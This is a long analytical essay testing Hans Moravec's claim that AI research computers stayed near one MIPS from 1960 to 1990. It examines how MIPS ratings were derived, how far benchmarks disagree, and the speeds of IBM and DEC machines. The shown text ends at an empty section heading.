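# Whether AI research computers really stayed near one MIPS from the 1960s to the 1990s

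## What Moravec claimed about AI computers from 1960 to 1990

Hans Moravec is a roboticist who worked on computer vision at Stanford University in the 1970s and later at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute. In the late 1990s he wrote that the computers artificial intelligence (AI) researchers used hardly got faster between 1960 and 1990, although computing in general improved about a hundred thousandfold. According to this claim, which people still repeat, the researchers' machines ran roughly one million instructions per second at both the start and the end of the period. If he is right, weak hardware may explain much of the field's slow progress in those decades.

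An instruction is one elementary step of a computer program, such as adding two ten-digit numbers or storing the result at a particular place in memory, the examples Moravec gives in *Rise of the Robots*, a 1999 Scientific American article. The processor is the part of a computer that carries out instructions, and MIPS, short for millions of instructions per second, is a rough measure of its speed. Although one MIPS is plenty for arithmetic, it is very little for processing images. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) estimated that a PDP-10, the usual AI computer of the 1970s and roughly a 1-MIPS machine, needed at least ten seconds to apply one simple filter to an image of 256 by 256 points, using tight hand-written code that took about 150 instructions per point.

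Most AI researchers in the 1970s shared computers through timesharing, in which one computer switches rapidly between many people's programs so that everyone can work at once, but each gets only part of the processor's time. In the 1980s, workstations began to replace the shared machines. A workstation is a single-user computer with a large display and a network connection, more powerful than a home computer.

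### The 1998 account, machine by machine

The best-known statement of the claim is in Moravec (1998), *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, where he writes that "the computer power available to AI programs barely budged from 1 MIPS" in three decades. The paper is mainly a forecast. Moravec compares the human retina with computer vision programs that do similar work, estimates that the retina is equivalent to about 1,000 MIPS, and scales up by volume to 100 million MIPS for the whole brain. He expects computers of that power to be cheap in the 2020s. He uses the plateau, the flat stretch from 1960 to 1990, to answer the objection that AI's modest progress over half a century gives little reason to expect much more from the next few decades. He replies that the field had "marked time" for thirty of those years.

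The hundred-thousandfold improvement in Moravec's comparison is in computing power per dollar, which he charts as MIPS per $1,000. He says computer capacity doubled every two years until 1980 and every eighteen months in the 1980s. Ten doublings from 1960 to 1980 give a factor of about 1,000, and the six to seven doublings in the 1980s give another factor of about 100, for a total of about 100,000. The gap between AI computers and the fastest machines was much smaller. By the paper's figures, a 1990 supercomputer did a billion calculations per second, or about 1,000 MIPS, so even a laboratory with the best computer in the world would have had only about a thousand times the one-MIPS plateau.

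Moravec supports the claim with a short history of AI computers and funding. In the 1950s there were only a few AI centres, and they had the largest computers available, commonly the IBM 704. The first reasoning and translation programs disappointed their backers. But the Soviet Union had launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in 1957, and the United States kept funding AI at a moderate level in case it suddenly succeeded elsewhere. The laboratories used this money to buy medium-sized machines from Digital Equipment Corporation, the PDP-1 and PDP-6. Military research funding shrank as the Vietnam War ended, and the laboratories used ageing PDP-10s for nearly all of the 1970s. Stanford's AI laboratory did slightly better because Digital gave it a faster model, the KL-10, which it had helped design. Funding recovered somewhat in the early 1980s, but more research groups shared it, and many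 bought Digital's VAX. Individual workstations followed from the middle of the decade.

| Period | Machine | Price in the 1998 paper | Speed in the 1998 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | IBM 704 | comparable to a 1998 supercomputer | "a good fraction of a MIPS" |
| 1960s | PDP-1, PDP-6 | a few million dollars | "a good fraction of a MIPS" |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | none given | just under 1 MIPS |
| Late 1970s | KL-10 at Stanford | a gift | 1.5 MIPS |
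| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | about $10,000 | about 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |
| 1994 | none named | none given | 30 MIPS |
| 1998 | none named | none given | 500 MIPS |

These are round numbers. In the exchange with commentators that followed the paper, Moravec (1998) called MIPS "a convenient common notation" and said that his figures for recent machines came from several benchmark suites, which usually agreed to better than a factor of two. The plateau also ended less sharply than the table suggests. Moravec says that power doubled every year after 1990. The rise from 30 MIPS in 1994 to 500 in 1998 fits that rate well, but projecting the same rate back from 1994 gives about 2 MIPS in 1990. In an earlier passage of the same paper, on programs that read printed text, he writes that "widely available computers"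 reached 10 MIPS at the end of the 1980s, so a researcher who had one was already above the plateau before 1990, when Moravec says it ended.

### The "big freeze" and the money

In *The big freeze*, a figure from his book *Robot*, Moravec (1998) plots the power of AI computers against time. The curve rises from 0.1 to 1 MIPS around 1960, stays flat for thirty years, and then climbs to about 1,000 MIPS in the 1990s. A separate, rising row of chess knights represents computer chess, which Moravec calls the major visible exception, since its prestige attracted large computer companies and talented machine designers. He adds two less public exceptions, petroleum exploration and intelligence gathering, where high returns justified using the largest computers. *AI's Sudden Boil*, a later slide of the same figure, explains that a special-purpose chess machine is plotted at the power of the smallest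 general-purpose computer that could emulate it. The machine could not have run ordinary AI programs at that speed.

The caption also carries Moravec's explanation. The power of a machine is the money spent on it multiplied by the computing that a dollar buys. If the second factor rises tenfold while the first falls tenfold, the machine is no faster than before. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, a preview of the book chapter in which the figure appears, says that the money available "fell just as fast" as computing got cheaper, and gives the steps:

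- $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s
- $1 million machines in the 1970s
- $100,000 minicomputers by the early 1980s
- $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s
- personal computers costing a few thousand dollars in the 1990s

After that, he says, there was no cheaper class of machine worth moving to, so AI machines got faster as computing prices fell. The price steps do not quite match the hundred-thousandfold gain, because the fall from $10 million to the $1,000 personal computer of 1990 is only ten-thousandfold. Taken literally, the two figures mean AI machines became about ten times faster over the period, which is roughly the rise from 0.1 to 1 MIPS that the chart places around 1960.

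Moravec gives two financial explanations for why AI computers stayed near one MIPS. He writes in the book's caption that funding for the field decreased, and that the "dilution" of money among more and more computers used up the gains in efficiency. Either would hold down the budget for a single machine, but they have very different implications for AI as a whole. Under the dilution explanation, the field's total computing power grew enormously even though the power of each computer did not, because a thousand 1-MIPS computers do a thousand times the work of one.

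Moravec also gives a smaller explanation in the 1998 paper. He writes that researchers stayed with 1-MIPS machines "partly from habit" and from a lingering opinion that such machines ought to have been enough. There is good evidence that this opinion existed. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI and Moravec's adviser at Stanford, replied to the 1976 essay within weeks, in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). McCarthy did not see faster machines as the bottleneck. He thought that "present computers well enough programmed can achieve human-level intelligence", and doubted that the ideas of the time would suffice even with a billion times the processing power. But he allowed that the shortest path to AI might well include the millionfold increase that Moravec wanted.

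Cost also favored small computers in robots. Moravec (1999), in *Robots Among Us*, points out that a mobile robot's computer could at best replace a human driver, whose work was worth perhaps $10 an hour, while supercomputer time cost at least $500 an hour.

### How the wording changed

Moravec had been complaining about weak computers for two decades before he published the 1998 paper, but his complaint changed. In the 1976 essay, he objected that existing machines fell short of the brain by a factor of about a million. He wrote that computers had improved tenfold every five years since the early days of AI, but that the results were "embarrassingly sparse". He came closer to the later claim in the revised version, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978). There he wrote that AI research had settled on computers "less powerful than absolutely necessary", and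 he put the largest scientific computers at about 100 times the speed of the KA-10, the older model of PDP-10. He was comparing AI's machines with the best ones at a single date, and did not yet claim that AI's own machines had stood still.

In *The Universal Robot* (1991), Moravec asks for a computer that can do a billion computations per second and describes it as about a thousand times as powerful as those "found on desks and in robots today", which puts those at about 1 MIPS. His texts from 1997 to 2004 claim that computer power stayed flat for several decades, but they differ on which systems this applied to. *Power and Presence* refers to "advanced Artificial Intelligence and Robotics systems". The body of the 1998 paper refers to "AI programs", and its captions to "individual AI programs". *Robots Among Us* narrows the claim to "research robots". *Rise of the Robots* narrows it again,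 to computers "readily available to robotics researchers" in the 1970s and 1980s, which leaves out the 1960s. Scientific American's later republication of *Rise of the Robots* raises the figure for the fastest desktop computers to 50,000 MIPS but leaves the sentence about the 1970s and 1980s unchanged. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), Moravec writes that as prices fell from one kind of computer to the next, "power per machine stayed about the same".

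The starting date also varies. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that when he first wrote up his estimates in 1974, the computers available to AI workers had stayed at 1 MIPS for 20 years and would stay there for another 15. That stretches the plateau from about 1954 to 1989, which is hard to reconcile with the chart, where the curve is still climbing from 0.1 MIPS around 1960. The texts also differ on when AI lost the best machines. According to the 1998 paper, AI centres had the largest computers in the 1950s but only medium-sized ones in the 1960s. According to *Power and Presence*, AI had access to supercomputers in the mid-1960s, while *Robots Among Us* puts that access in the early 1960s.

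Some of this is the looseness of popular writing, and Moravec told a critic that the 1998 paper was a popular chapter. But the change from programs to robots matters. A robot has to see and move while the world moves around it, so it can't make up for a slow computer by taking longer. A program that searches for a proof can, to some extent. The 1998 paper gives the example of EQP, a theorem prover that in 1996 ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer, or about 150 trillion instructions, and settled a problem that had been open for sixty years. A 1-MIPS machine would have needed almost five years, which is impractical but would still have produced the proof. The plateau would therefore have done the most harm to robotics, Moravec's own field.

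### Who relies on the claim now

*Reflections on 2025* (Albanie, 2025), an essay by a computer-vision researcher who now evaluates AI models, repeated the claim at the end of that year. Albanie calls the idea that progress in AI comes mainly from more computing power the "Compute Theory of Everything", and he traces it to Moravec's essays of 1976 and 1998. He uses the plateau as a historical test case. In his account, AI researchers had about 1 MIPS from roughly 1960 to 1990, and the field languished, then revived when computers got faster. He expects the far larger computers now on order to bring further gains in the same way.

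New Savanna's *The compute theory of everything*, a blog post of 8 January 2026, excerpted the essay. An investment newsletter, MBI Deep Dives' *The Compute Theory of Everything*, reprinted Moravec's whole machine-by-machine passage and praised it as a lucid explanation of AI's long winter. The newsletter's writer had not believed in human-level AI and came away less sure of that view. Neither Albanie nor the newsletter checks the figures against the machines, so these recent uses spread the claim without adding evidence for it.

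Albanie also changes the claim in retelling it. He says the computing power available to "a typical AI researcher" stayed flat, but Moravec's figures are the speeds of machines. For as long as researchers shared machines, each had far less computing power than the machine's full speed.

### Four meanings of "power available to AI"

The economist Robin Hanson also asked Moravec in March 1998 whether the relevant computer was the median researcher's or the best one any AI researcher could get. The phrase "power available to AI" has at least four meanings, and each gives a separate history of computing power.

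Machine speed is the MIPS of the processor that ran a laboratory's ordinary AI programs. Personal share is machine speed multiplied by the fraction of processor time that one researcher got. The largest run is the total number of instructions that one researcher could use on a single program, including nights and weekends, so it measures total work rather than speed. The largest accessible machine is the fastest computer that any AI group used for AI work at a given date, even if few people used it.

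Machine speed, personal share and largest run can differ widely. In a hypothetical 1975 laboratory, ten researchers share one timeshared computer of 1 MIPS. When all ten are running programs, each gets a tenth of the processor, so machine speed is 1 MIPS and personal share is 0.1 MIPS. Occasionally, one researcher has the computer alone from Friday evening to Monday morning. The largest run is therefore 60 hours at 1 MIPS, or 216 billion instructions.

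In 1985 the laboratory scraps the shared computer and buys ten workstations of 1 MIPS each. Machine speed is the same as it was ten years earlier, but each researcher's share of computing power has risen tenfold. The largest run depends on how people use the workstations. If everyone needs theirs during the week and long jobs still wait for the weekend, it remains 216 billion instructions, but a researcher who goes away for four weeks and leaves a program running gets 2.4 trillion. Meanwhile, a group at another university borrows a 100-MIPS supercomputer to play chess. The field's largest accessible machine is now a hundred times faster than any in the laboratory, but this gives the laboratory's researchers no additional computing power.

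If the laboratory had replaced its shared computer in 1980 with a 2 MIPS machine and let the number of users grow to forty, the computer's speed would have doubled, but each user's share of the computing power would have halved.

Moravec's table lists machine speeds. The phrase "individual AI programs" in his captions suggests something closer to each user's share of a machine, and his own earlier writing suggests that this share grew. In 1976 he estimated that timesharing cut the power of a PDP-10 about tenfold for each user. A researcher who moved from a PDP-10 to a Sun-3 of about the same speed would therefore have gone from roughly 0.1 MIPS to 1 MIPS, but the curve in his chart stays flat. Moravec knew that researchers valued the change, since he describes them in the 1998 paper as revelling in "the luxury of having their own computers".

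Moravec's 1978 essay also covers the largest run and the largest accessible machine. He was writing programs to steer a vehicle by television camera, and each image took several minutes of computing. To test whether a change had improved the program, he often had to process tens of images, which took hours. Many of the ideas he most wanted to try would have slowed the program by another factor of 10 or 100, stretching a typical run to days or weeks. The essay also reports that a chess program from Northwestern University won the Minnesota Open in March 1977 on a Control Data Cyber-176, a computer about 20 times as fast as any that chess programs had used before.

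## How a computer's speed in MIPS was worked out

Each of these measures starts from a speed in MIPS, and the plateau compares such speeds for machines built thirty years apart. The definition looks simple. A processor works in cycles, the ticks of its internal clock, and every instruction takes one or more of them, so

MIPS = clock rate ÷ (cycles per instruction × 1,000,000)

where the clock rate is in cycles per second. A processor that has 5 million cycles a second and needs five of them for each instruction runs at 1 MIPS.

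In *The Progress of Computing*, the economist Nordhaus (2002) compares measuring a computer in MIPS to judging an engine by its revolutions per minute. The formula doesn't account for which instructions the machine is running, although a division takes far more work than an addition. It also doesn't account for the length of the machine's words, the groups of bits that a processor handles at once. Digital's PDP-1 had 18-bit words and its PDP-10 had 36-bit words, so adding two 36-bit numbers takes one addition on the PDP-10 but at least two on the PDP-1, plus some work to carry between the halves. Two machines with the same MIPS can therefore do very different amounts of work.

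### The machine that defined 1 MIPS

By convention, Digital's VAX-11/780 is a 1-MIPS machine. *A Characterization of Processor Performance in the VAX-11/780*, published in 1984 by two Digital engineers, Emer and Clark, reports measurements of what it actually did. They attached a board that kept a separate count for each step of the microcode, the built-in program that carries out the processor's instructions. They measured five workloads for about an hour each. Two came from timeshared machines in real use at Digital, with about 15 and 30 people logged in, and three simulated 32 or 40 users. The engineers excluded idle time.

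This machine, which defined 1 MIPS, had a cycle time of 200 nanoseconds, and its average instruction took 10.593 cycles. That comes to 2.12 microseconds per instruction, so it ran about 472,000 of its own instructions a second, or 0.47 MIPS.

The processor spent about a fifth of its time, 2.13 of the 10.59 cycles per instruction, waiting for memory. The VAX had a cache, a small fast memory that holds recently used data, but the processor usually waited six cycles when the data it needed was not there. Without any waiting, it would have executed about 590,000 instructions a second. A rating worked out from the processor's design alone, assuming data was always ready, would therefore have been a quarter too high.

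Individual instructions varied much more than this. Simple ones, such as moves, additions and branches, made up 84 percent of those executed. Not counting the time to decode an instruction and fetch its data, the average simple instruction took little more than one cycle, the average instruction in the group that handles procedure calls and returns took 45, and the average character-string instruction took 117. Calls and returns were 3 percent of the instructions executed but took about 14 percent of the time. A program that made many calls would therefore have had a much lower MIPS figure than one doing plain arithmetic on the same machine.

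The VAX came to stand for 1 MIPS although it executed only about half a million instructions a second. According to Antonio, a contributor to a mailing list for collectors of old computers, it did about as well on a standard test program as an IBM System/370 Model 158, which executed about a million. A mailing-list post is weak evidence, but older ratings agree with it. *CPU Price Performance 1944-2003*, McCallum's large table of processor ratings, reproduces figures Edward Lias published in 1980, which put the IBM machine at 829,000 operations a second and the VAX at 831,000. If that is right, one VAX instruction did about as much work as two IBM instructions, and "1 MIPS" meant the speed of the IBM mainframe.

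The convention made MIPS a ratio, so a machine rated at 10 VAX MIPS does a job ten times as fast as the VAX-11/780, however many instructions it needs. This matters most for the workstations of the late 1980s, many of which had reduced instruction sets (RISC), meaning fewer and simpler instructions. Suppose a RISC workstation executes 10 million instructions a second but needs two of them for each VAX instruction. It does the work of 5 million VAX instructions a second, and dividing by the VAX's 472,000 gives 10.6 VAX MIPS. The manufacturer's raw count of 10 MIPS is about right only because the corrections for the extra instructions and for the VAX's actual speed happen to nearly cancel. If the workstation needed three instructions for each VAX instruction, its rating would be only about 7 VAX MIPS.

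### Ratings from instruction times

Before there were standard test programs, people rated computers mainly from tables of how long each instruction took. *MIPS* (Richardson 1987), a paper written for NASA by an analyst at the research contractor MITRE, describes the usual procedure, which was to take a weighted average of the rates for individual instructions. The problem is that the rating depends on the weights. A machine that adds in 2 microseconds and multiplies in 10 averages 3 microseconds per operation if there are seven additions to each multiplication, which gives a rating of 0.33 MIPS. With equal numbers of each, the average is 6 microseconds and the rating falls to 0.17 MIPS.

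Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation made the best-known ratings of this type in 1966. He took his weights from real work, using 100 scientific problems for the IBM 704 and 7090 and nine commercial programs for the IBM 705. Shape of Code's *Cost/performance analysis of 1944-1967 computers*, a reanalysis of the data, reports that he used about 30 characteristics of each system and rated 225 computers available up to 1963, then another 63 up to 1967. The same post notes that MIPS came into general use only in the 1980s, so a MIPS figure for a 1965 machine is usually a later conversion.

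Knight was rating whole computer systems. As Nordhaus summarises the formula, the rating is proportional to

√[(word length − 7) × memory ÷ (calculation time + input-output time)]

which means that a machine with four times the memory gets twice the rating even if its processor is no faster. That may be fair to a customer choosing a computer, but it is a different quantity from machine speed. Lias's 1980 list, which covers 237 systems, is closer to machine speed, because he weighted the timings of processor instructions and gave the result in thousands of operations per second.

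### Ratings from test programs

A benchmark is a program that people run on many machines to compare them. Benchmarks improve on instruction tables because their results include the effects of memory and of the compiler, the software that translates a program into the machine's instructions. Most MIPS ratings of the late 1980s were based on Dhrystone, a short program from 1984 that imitates ordinary work with whole numbers. The VAX-11/780 scored 1,758 on version 1.1 and 1,657 on version 2.1, and analysts divided another machine's score by one of these to get its MIPS. A score of 17,580 is 10 MIPS by the first divisor and 10.6 by the second, so using the wrong version's divisor changes the rating by about 6 percent.

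Henning (2021), in *How Many VAXes Fit in the Palms of Your Hands?*, writes that Dhrystone and the older Whetstone, which concentrates on scientific arithmetic, consist of program fragments and may miss important features of real applications. Dhrystone had rules for running it, but nobody enforced them. Henning also describes a 1985 performance report from a minicomputer maker in which two of fifty Fortran benchmarks finished in zero seconds because the compiler had recognised that they produced nothing useful and removed the code.

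The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), an industry body, published its first benchmark results in 1989. It used application programs, controlled their source code and checked that their answers were acceptable. SPEC again used the VAX-11/780 as the unit, with a score of 1.0.

None of the ratings before SPEC used a Lisp program, though most American AI research used Lisp. A reader's comment under Shape of Code's *Relative performance of computers from the 1950s/60s/70s* gives one user's view of the difference this made. The reader had worked in the group behind MACSYMA, an algebra program written in Lisp, and had the group's KL-10 to himself at nights and weekends. He calls 1 MIPS "a gross overestimate" for the VAX. This is only a recollection, but he had used the machines for AI-style work.

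### How Moravec rated his machines

Moravec's list mixes these methods. For the older machines he used a formula from an appendix to his 1988 book *Mind Children*, which treats a computer's power as the amount of information it produces per second. In Nordhaus's version, with times in microseconds, it is

MIPS = 0.05 × [6 + log₂(memory) + word length] ÷ [(7 × addition time + multiplication time) ÷ 8]

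The first bracket is the number of bits in one operation. The second is the average time per operation, assuming seven additions for each multiplication. The factor of 0.05 scales the result so that the VAX-11/780 rates 1 MIPS.

For a machine that adds in 1 microsecond, multiplies in 5, and has 32-bit words and 640 bits of memory, the first bracket is 6 + 9.3 + 32 = 47.3 and the second is 1.5 microseconds, so the rating is 0.05 × 47.3 ÷ 1.5, or about 1.6 MIPS. An earlier draft, *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus, 2001), uses the same example but gives 1 MIPS. The 2002 version raises the speed to 20 million additions a second and still gives 1 MIPS, where the printed formula gives about 32. The 2002 example looks like a mistake in applying the 0.05, but the formula passes a rough check against the VAX. With 32-bit words, the 8 megabytes of memory on the machines that Emer and Clark measured,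 and multiplication again taking five times as long as addition, it gives 1 MIPS when an addition takes 2.1 microseconds, which is almost exactly the average instruction time they found.

The formula needs only four numbers, so Moravec could apply it to nearly any computer since 1940. But it leaves out procedure calls, waiting for memory, and input and output. It also rates machines with short words too highly. If nothing else changes, going from 36-bit to 18-bit words lowers the rating by only about a quarter, although the machine then needs at least twice as many additions to handle the same numbers.

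Moravec used benchmarks for recent machines. He counted one point on SPEC's 1992 suite as 1 MIPS, one point on the 1995 suite as 40 MIPS, and one point on MacBench, a test for Macintosh computers, as 0.66 MIPS. The first conversion follows from the convention of rating the VAX at 1 MIPS, because SPEC's 1992 suite still used the VAX as its unit.

The underlying data vary in quality. Moravec (1998) charts MIPS per $1,000 for 150 computers in *Faster than exponential growth in computing power*. A note to the chart credits students in a 1994 computer architecture class at New York University with the figures for 1987 to 1994, the years in which the plateau is supposed to have ended. Nordhaus, whose study grew out of Moravec's list, found that it had little documentation and some errors, and set about checking the numbers against original sources. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing*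 points out that a dataset by Koh and Magee also comes largely from Moravec, so a later chart that agrees with his may simply reuse his data.

### Sandberg's objection

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, 1998), Anders Sandberg, a Swedish computational neuroscientist, wrote that MIPS is "very sensitive to the kind of benchmark used and the architecture". He thought it probably worked for similar programs on similar machines but doubted that it was useful for very different ones. He saw no better measure, though, and added that the uncertainty would matter less for order-of-magnitude estimates.

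Moravec replied that his benchmark suites agreed to within a factor of two, and that they exercise a computer's memory and cache as well as its arithmetic. This seems right for machines of the 1990s. Nordhaus (2001) found that Dhrystone and SPEC ratings were highly correlated, with relative performance differing by up to 25 percent from one benchmark to another. But nobody ran SPEC on a PDP-6, so the reply applies only to the years after the plateau and perhaps the last few years of it. Sandberg's objection is strongest for the plateau's first twenty-five years.

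Richardson had reached much the same view as Sandberg, although his paper defends MIPS against critics who called it meaningless. He reports a high correlation between published MIPS and measured performance, but only for computers of similar design doing equivalent work, and he considers wide variation between dissimilar machines inevitable. The machines in Moravec's history differ widely in design, so the plateau depends on the kind of comparison Richardson warned about.

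### How far the ratings disagree

The rating methods also changed during the period. A later version of Nordhaus's study, *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), uses Knight's formula for machines up to 1972, instruction rates into the 1980s, Dhrystone from 1984 to 1990 and SPEC from 1993. Any error in joining one method to the next makes growth appear larger or smaller than it was.

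McCallum's table shows how large such errors are, because it gives both Knight's and Lias's ratings for eight IBM models. All eight belong to one family and run largely the same instructions, so they should be easy to compare.

| IBM model | Year in McCallum's table | Lias, thousand operations/s | Knight, thousand operations/s | Knight ÷ Lias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360/30 | 1965 | 36 | 12 | 0.3 |
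| 360/40 | 1965 | 70 | 41 | 0.6 |
| 360/50 | 1965 | 158 | 167 | 1.1 |
| 360/65 | 1965 | 568 | 1,061 | 1.9 |
| 370/145 | 1971 | 300 | 446 | 1.5 |
| 370/155 | 1971 | 550 | 1,203 | 2.2 |
| 370/165 | 1971 | 1,900 | 3,515 | 1.9 |
| 370/135 | 1972 | 161 | 172 | 1.1 |

For a single machine, the two methods typically differ by a bit less than a factor of two, and at worst by a factor of three. But the plateau depends on the ratio between two machines' speeds, where the errors can compound. The 370/155 was 15 times as fast as the 360/30 by Lias's ratings and 103 times as fast by Knight's. A third set of ratings in the table gives 13.5 times, which suggests that Knight's figure is the outlier.

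Mixing methods can reverse the speed ranking of two machines. McCallum's combined column puts the IBM 360/65 at 1.06 and the 360/75 at 0.84, which makes the higher model look slower. The first figure comes from Knight and the second from Lias. On Lias's ratings alone, the 360/75 is about a quarter faster.

The ratings of some AI research computers have the same problem to a lesser degree. Lias rates the KL-10 and the VAX-11/780 almost equally, at 829,000 and 831,000 operations a second. Another scale in McCallum's table uses Digital's small LSI-11 computer as its unit. On that scale the KL-10 scores 79 and the VAX 54, which makes the KL-10 almost one and a half times as fast. Moravec's figure of 1.5 MIPS for the KL-10 agrees with the second comparison.

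*Relative performance of computers from the 1950s/60s/70s* covers far more machines. It combines 1,306 ratings from four methods, including Knight's, Lias's and Whetstone, with about 20 percent overlap between any two. Plotted against each other on a logarithmic scale, the ratings fall along straight lines, so the methods rank the machines in broadly the same order. But the post's author could not find a reliable way to put error bounds on the combined ratings.

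The eight IBM models allow a rough guess at those bounds. If Knight's and Lias's figures are equally inaccurate, the ratio between any two machines is typically uncertain by a factor of about two, and in one case out of twenty by a factor of more than three and a half. The sample is small, and models from one manufacturer are easier to compare, so the error is probably larger for the more varied machines used in AI.

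The gap between addition speed and Knight's rating is larger still for machines from around 1960. McCallum lists an addition time of 10 microseconds for the PDP-1, which is 100,000 additions a second, and a Knight rating of only 3,100 operations a second. For the IBM 704 the two figures are 42,000 and 6,400. Part of the gap must come from Knight's allowance for memory size and for input and output. For these early machines, a MIPS figure means little without the method used to calculate it, and addition times are a safer guide to speed than Knight's ratings.

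MIPS ratings for machines from the mid-1960s on are too imprecise to show a twofold or threefold change in speed, so a laboratory could have made such a gain while its rating stayed at "about 1 MIPS". A tenfold change would be hard to miss, provided both ratings describe the processor and not the whole system. Over thirty years, a threefold rise is less than 4 percent a year and a tenfold rise about 8 percent, whereas the hundred-thousandfold improvement that Moravec contrasts with the plateau is 47 percent a year. The ratings can therefore show whether AI's machines kept up with computing in general, but they can't show that the machines' speed stayed constant.

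## AI machines from 1956 to 1980: IBM mainframes, the PDP-6 and the PDP-10

The groups that did most AI research before 1980 used only about ten kinds of computer, so it is practical to check Moravec's history one machine at a time. The main evidence is addition times for the oldest computers and published ratings for the later ones.

### Which groups used which machines

In the 1950s AI researchers wrote programs for large scientific computers that belonged to IBM, a university computing centre or a defence contractor. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon of Carnegie, for example, started on the RAND Corporation's JOHNNIAC. Arthur Samuel's checkers program and Alex Bernstein's chess program, both written at IBM, ran on the IBM 704. IBM brought out another vacuum-tube computer, the 709, in 1958, although Moravec calls the 704 the last. The transistorised 7090 followed at the end of 1959, and the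 improved 7094 in 1962.

MIT's computing centre had all four models in turn. *The Evolution of the DECsystem 10* (Bell, Kotok and colleagues, 1977) is a history of the PDP-6 and PDP-10 by the Digital engineers who designed them. According to it, by the spring of 1963 MIT was running a timesharing system called CTSS on a 7090, which gave each of 32 users room for a program of 32K words (K stands for 1,024). Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN), a research company near MIT, was already timesharing one of Digital's small PDP-1s. That machine swapped users' programs between memory and a rotating drum, and limited each program to 4K words.

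The PDP-6 was a much larger machine. McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, a founder of MIT's AI group, advised Digital on it and influenced its design. Digital meant it for timesharing and for laboratories that wanted to attach their own equipment, which suited groups with cameras and robot arms. MIT and Stanford each bought one. SRI, a research institute near Stanford, controlled its mobile robot Shakey with an SDS 940, a timesharing computer that came out of a Berkeley project. BBN used the same model for Lisp.

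By the early 1970s MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon, SRI and BBN all had PDP-10s. Digital made three successive processors for the PDP-10, the KA10, KI10 and KL10, which ran nearly the same instructions as the PDP-6. Carnegie Mellon also built C.mmp, an experimental computer made of many small processors.

| Machine | First delivered | Price | Memory, in words | Time to add | Speed, MIPS | A known AI program |
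|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM 704 | 1955–56 | $1.7–2 million | 8K | 24 µs | 0.04–0.05 | Samuel's checkers program |
| IBM 7090 | 1959 | $2.3–3 million | 32K | 4.4 µs | 0.2–0.3 | SAINT (calculus) |
| PDP-1 | 1960 | $120,000–150,000 | 8K, of 18 bits | 10 µs | 0.05–0.12 | an early Lisp system |
| IBM 7094 | 1962 | $2.6 million | 32K | 4 µs | 0.25–0.6 | ELIZA (conversation) |
| PDP-6 | 1964 | $300,000 | 16K | about 4 µs | 0.17–0.33 | Mac Hack (chess) |
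| SDS 940 | 1966 | – | up to 64K, of 24 bits | 3.5 µs | 0.1–0.3 | control of Shakey |
| PDP-10, KA10 | 1967 | $500,000 | 128K | 2.1 µs | 0.2–0.65 | Moravec's vehicle vision |
| PDP-10, KI10 | 1972 | $750,000 | up to 4,096K | – | 0.6 | MYCIN (medical diagnosis) |
| PDP-10, KL10 | 1975 | $500,000–900,000 | 1,024K | – | 1.0–2.3 | MACSYMA (algebra) |

A microsecond (µs) is a millionth of a second, and words are 36 bits long unless the table gives another length. Most of the memory sizes are those Moravec assumed in the computer list attached to his 1998 paper, and real installations varied. The speed ranges cover additions per second, the ratings in Moravec's list and McCallum's ratings on the VAX scale. They leave out Knight's low ratings of complete systems and use his work only for the upper 7094 figure, which is double Moravec's rating of the 7090 because Knight rated the 7094 at almost twice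 the 7090.

The prices are less precise than they look. McCallum gives $542,468 for a PDP-1, although Digital's base price was $120,000. The likely reason is that, as Shape of Code explains, Knight recorded cost as the seconds of computer time a dollar would rent. McCallum seems to have converted rents into purchase prices, since his table has exactly $343,599 for two unrelated computers, the SDS 920 and the NCR 315. Neither McCallum nor Moravec lists the SDS 940, but both list the older 920. Moravec's 0.105 MIPS for the 920 is the low end of the range for the 940.

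### The IBM 704 and 7090

Moravec credits the 704 with "a good fraction of a MIPS". The machine did 42,000 additions a second, or about 0.04 MIPS, and multiplications took far longer. The list attached to the same paper gives 0.054 MIPS, which contradicts his description. If "a good fraction" means a quarter to a half, he overstates the speed by a factor of five to ten.

McCallum's table gives 12 microseconds for an addition on the IBM 7090, which can't be correct. The same row gives a clock rate of 0.455 million cycles a second, or 2.2 microseconds per cycle. An addition on these early machines took two memory cycles, one to fetch the instruction and one to fetch the number. The PDP-1, for example, had 5-microsecond memory and took 10 microseconds to add. Two cycles on the 7090 take 4.4 microseconds, which allows about 230,000 additions a second.

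Moravec's rating of the 7090, 0.326 MIPS, supports the shorter addition time. His formula averages seven additions with each multiplication. If each addition took 12 microseconds, the average would be at least 10.5 microseconds even if multiplication took no time, and the rating could not exceed 0.30 MIPS.

### The PDP-1 and PDP-6

Moravec uses the same phrase, "a good fraction of a MIPS", for the PDP-1 and PDP-6. His list rates the PDP-1 at 0.124 MIPS, but its short words would have limited it to at most 50,000 additions of 36-bit numbers a second, about the same as a 704. That was remarkable for a machine at roughly a fifteenth of the price, but the PDP-1 still ran at a tenth of a MIPS at best.

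The PDP-6 is harder to rate. Moravec's list has 0.169 MIPS, and working backwards through his formula shows that something is probably wrong with this figure. For a machine with 16K words of 36 bits, the formula gives

3.06 ÷ average operation time in microseconds = 0.169

so the average operation would have taken 18 microseconds. The same calculation for the PDP-1 gives 16.6 microseconds. The PDP-6 would then have been slower at each operation than the small machine it was meant to outclass, although Bell and colleagues write that memories with a 2-microsecond cycle were coming into production as they designed it, against 5 microseconds on the PDP-1.

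The figure can be corrected using the PDP-10's speed. The KA10 was about twice as fast as the PDP-6, and Moravec lists it at 0.655 MIPS, which implies 0.33 MIPS for the PDP-6. The PDP-6's addition time of about 4 microseconds, also twice the KA10's, suggests 0.25 MIPS. The PDP-6 therefore ran at roughly a quarter to a third of a MIPS, which fits Moravec's prose better than the figure in his list.

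### The PDP-10 at "just under 1 MIPS"

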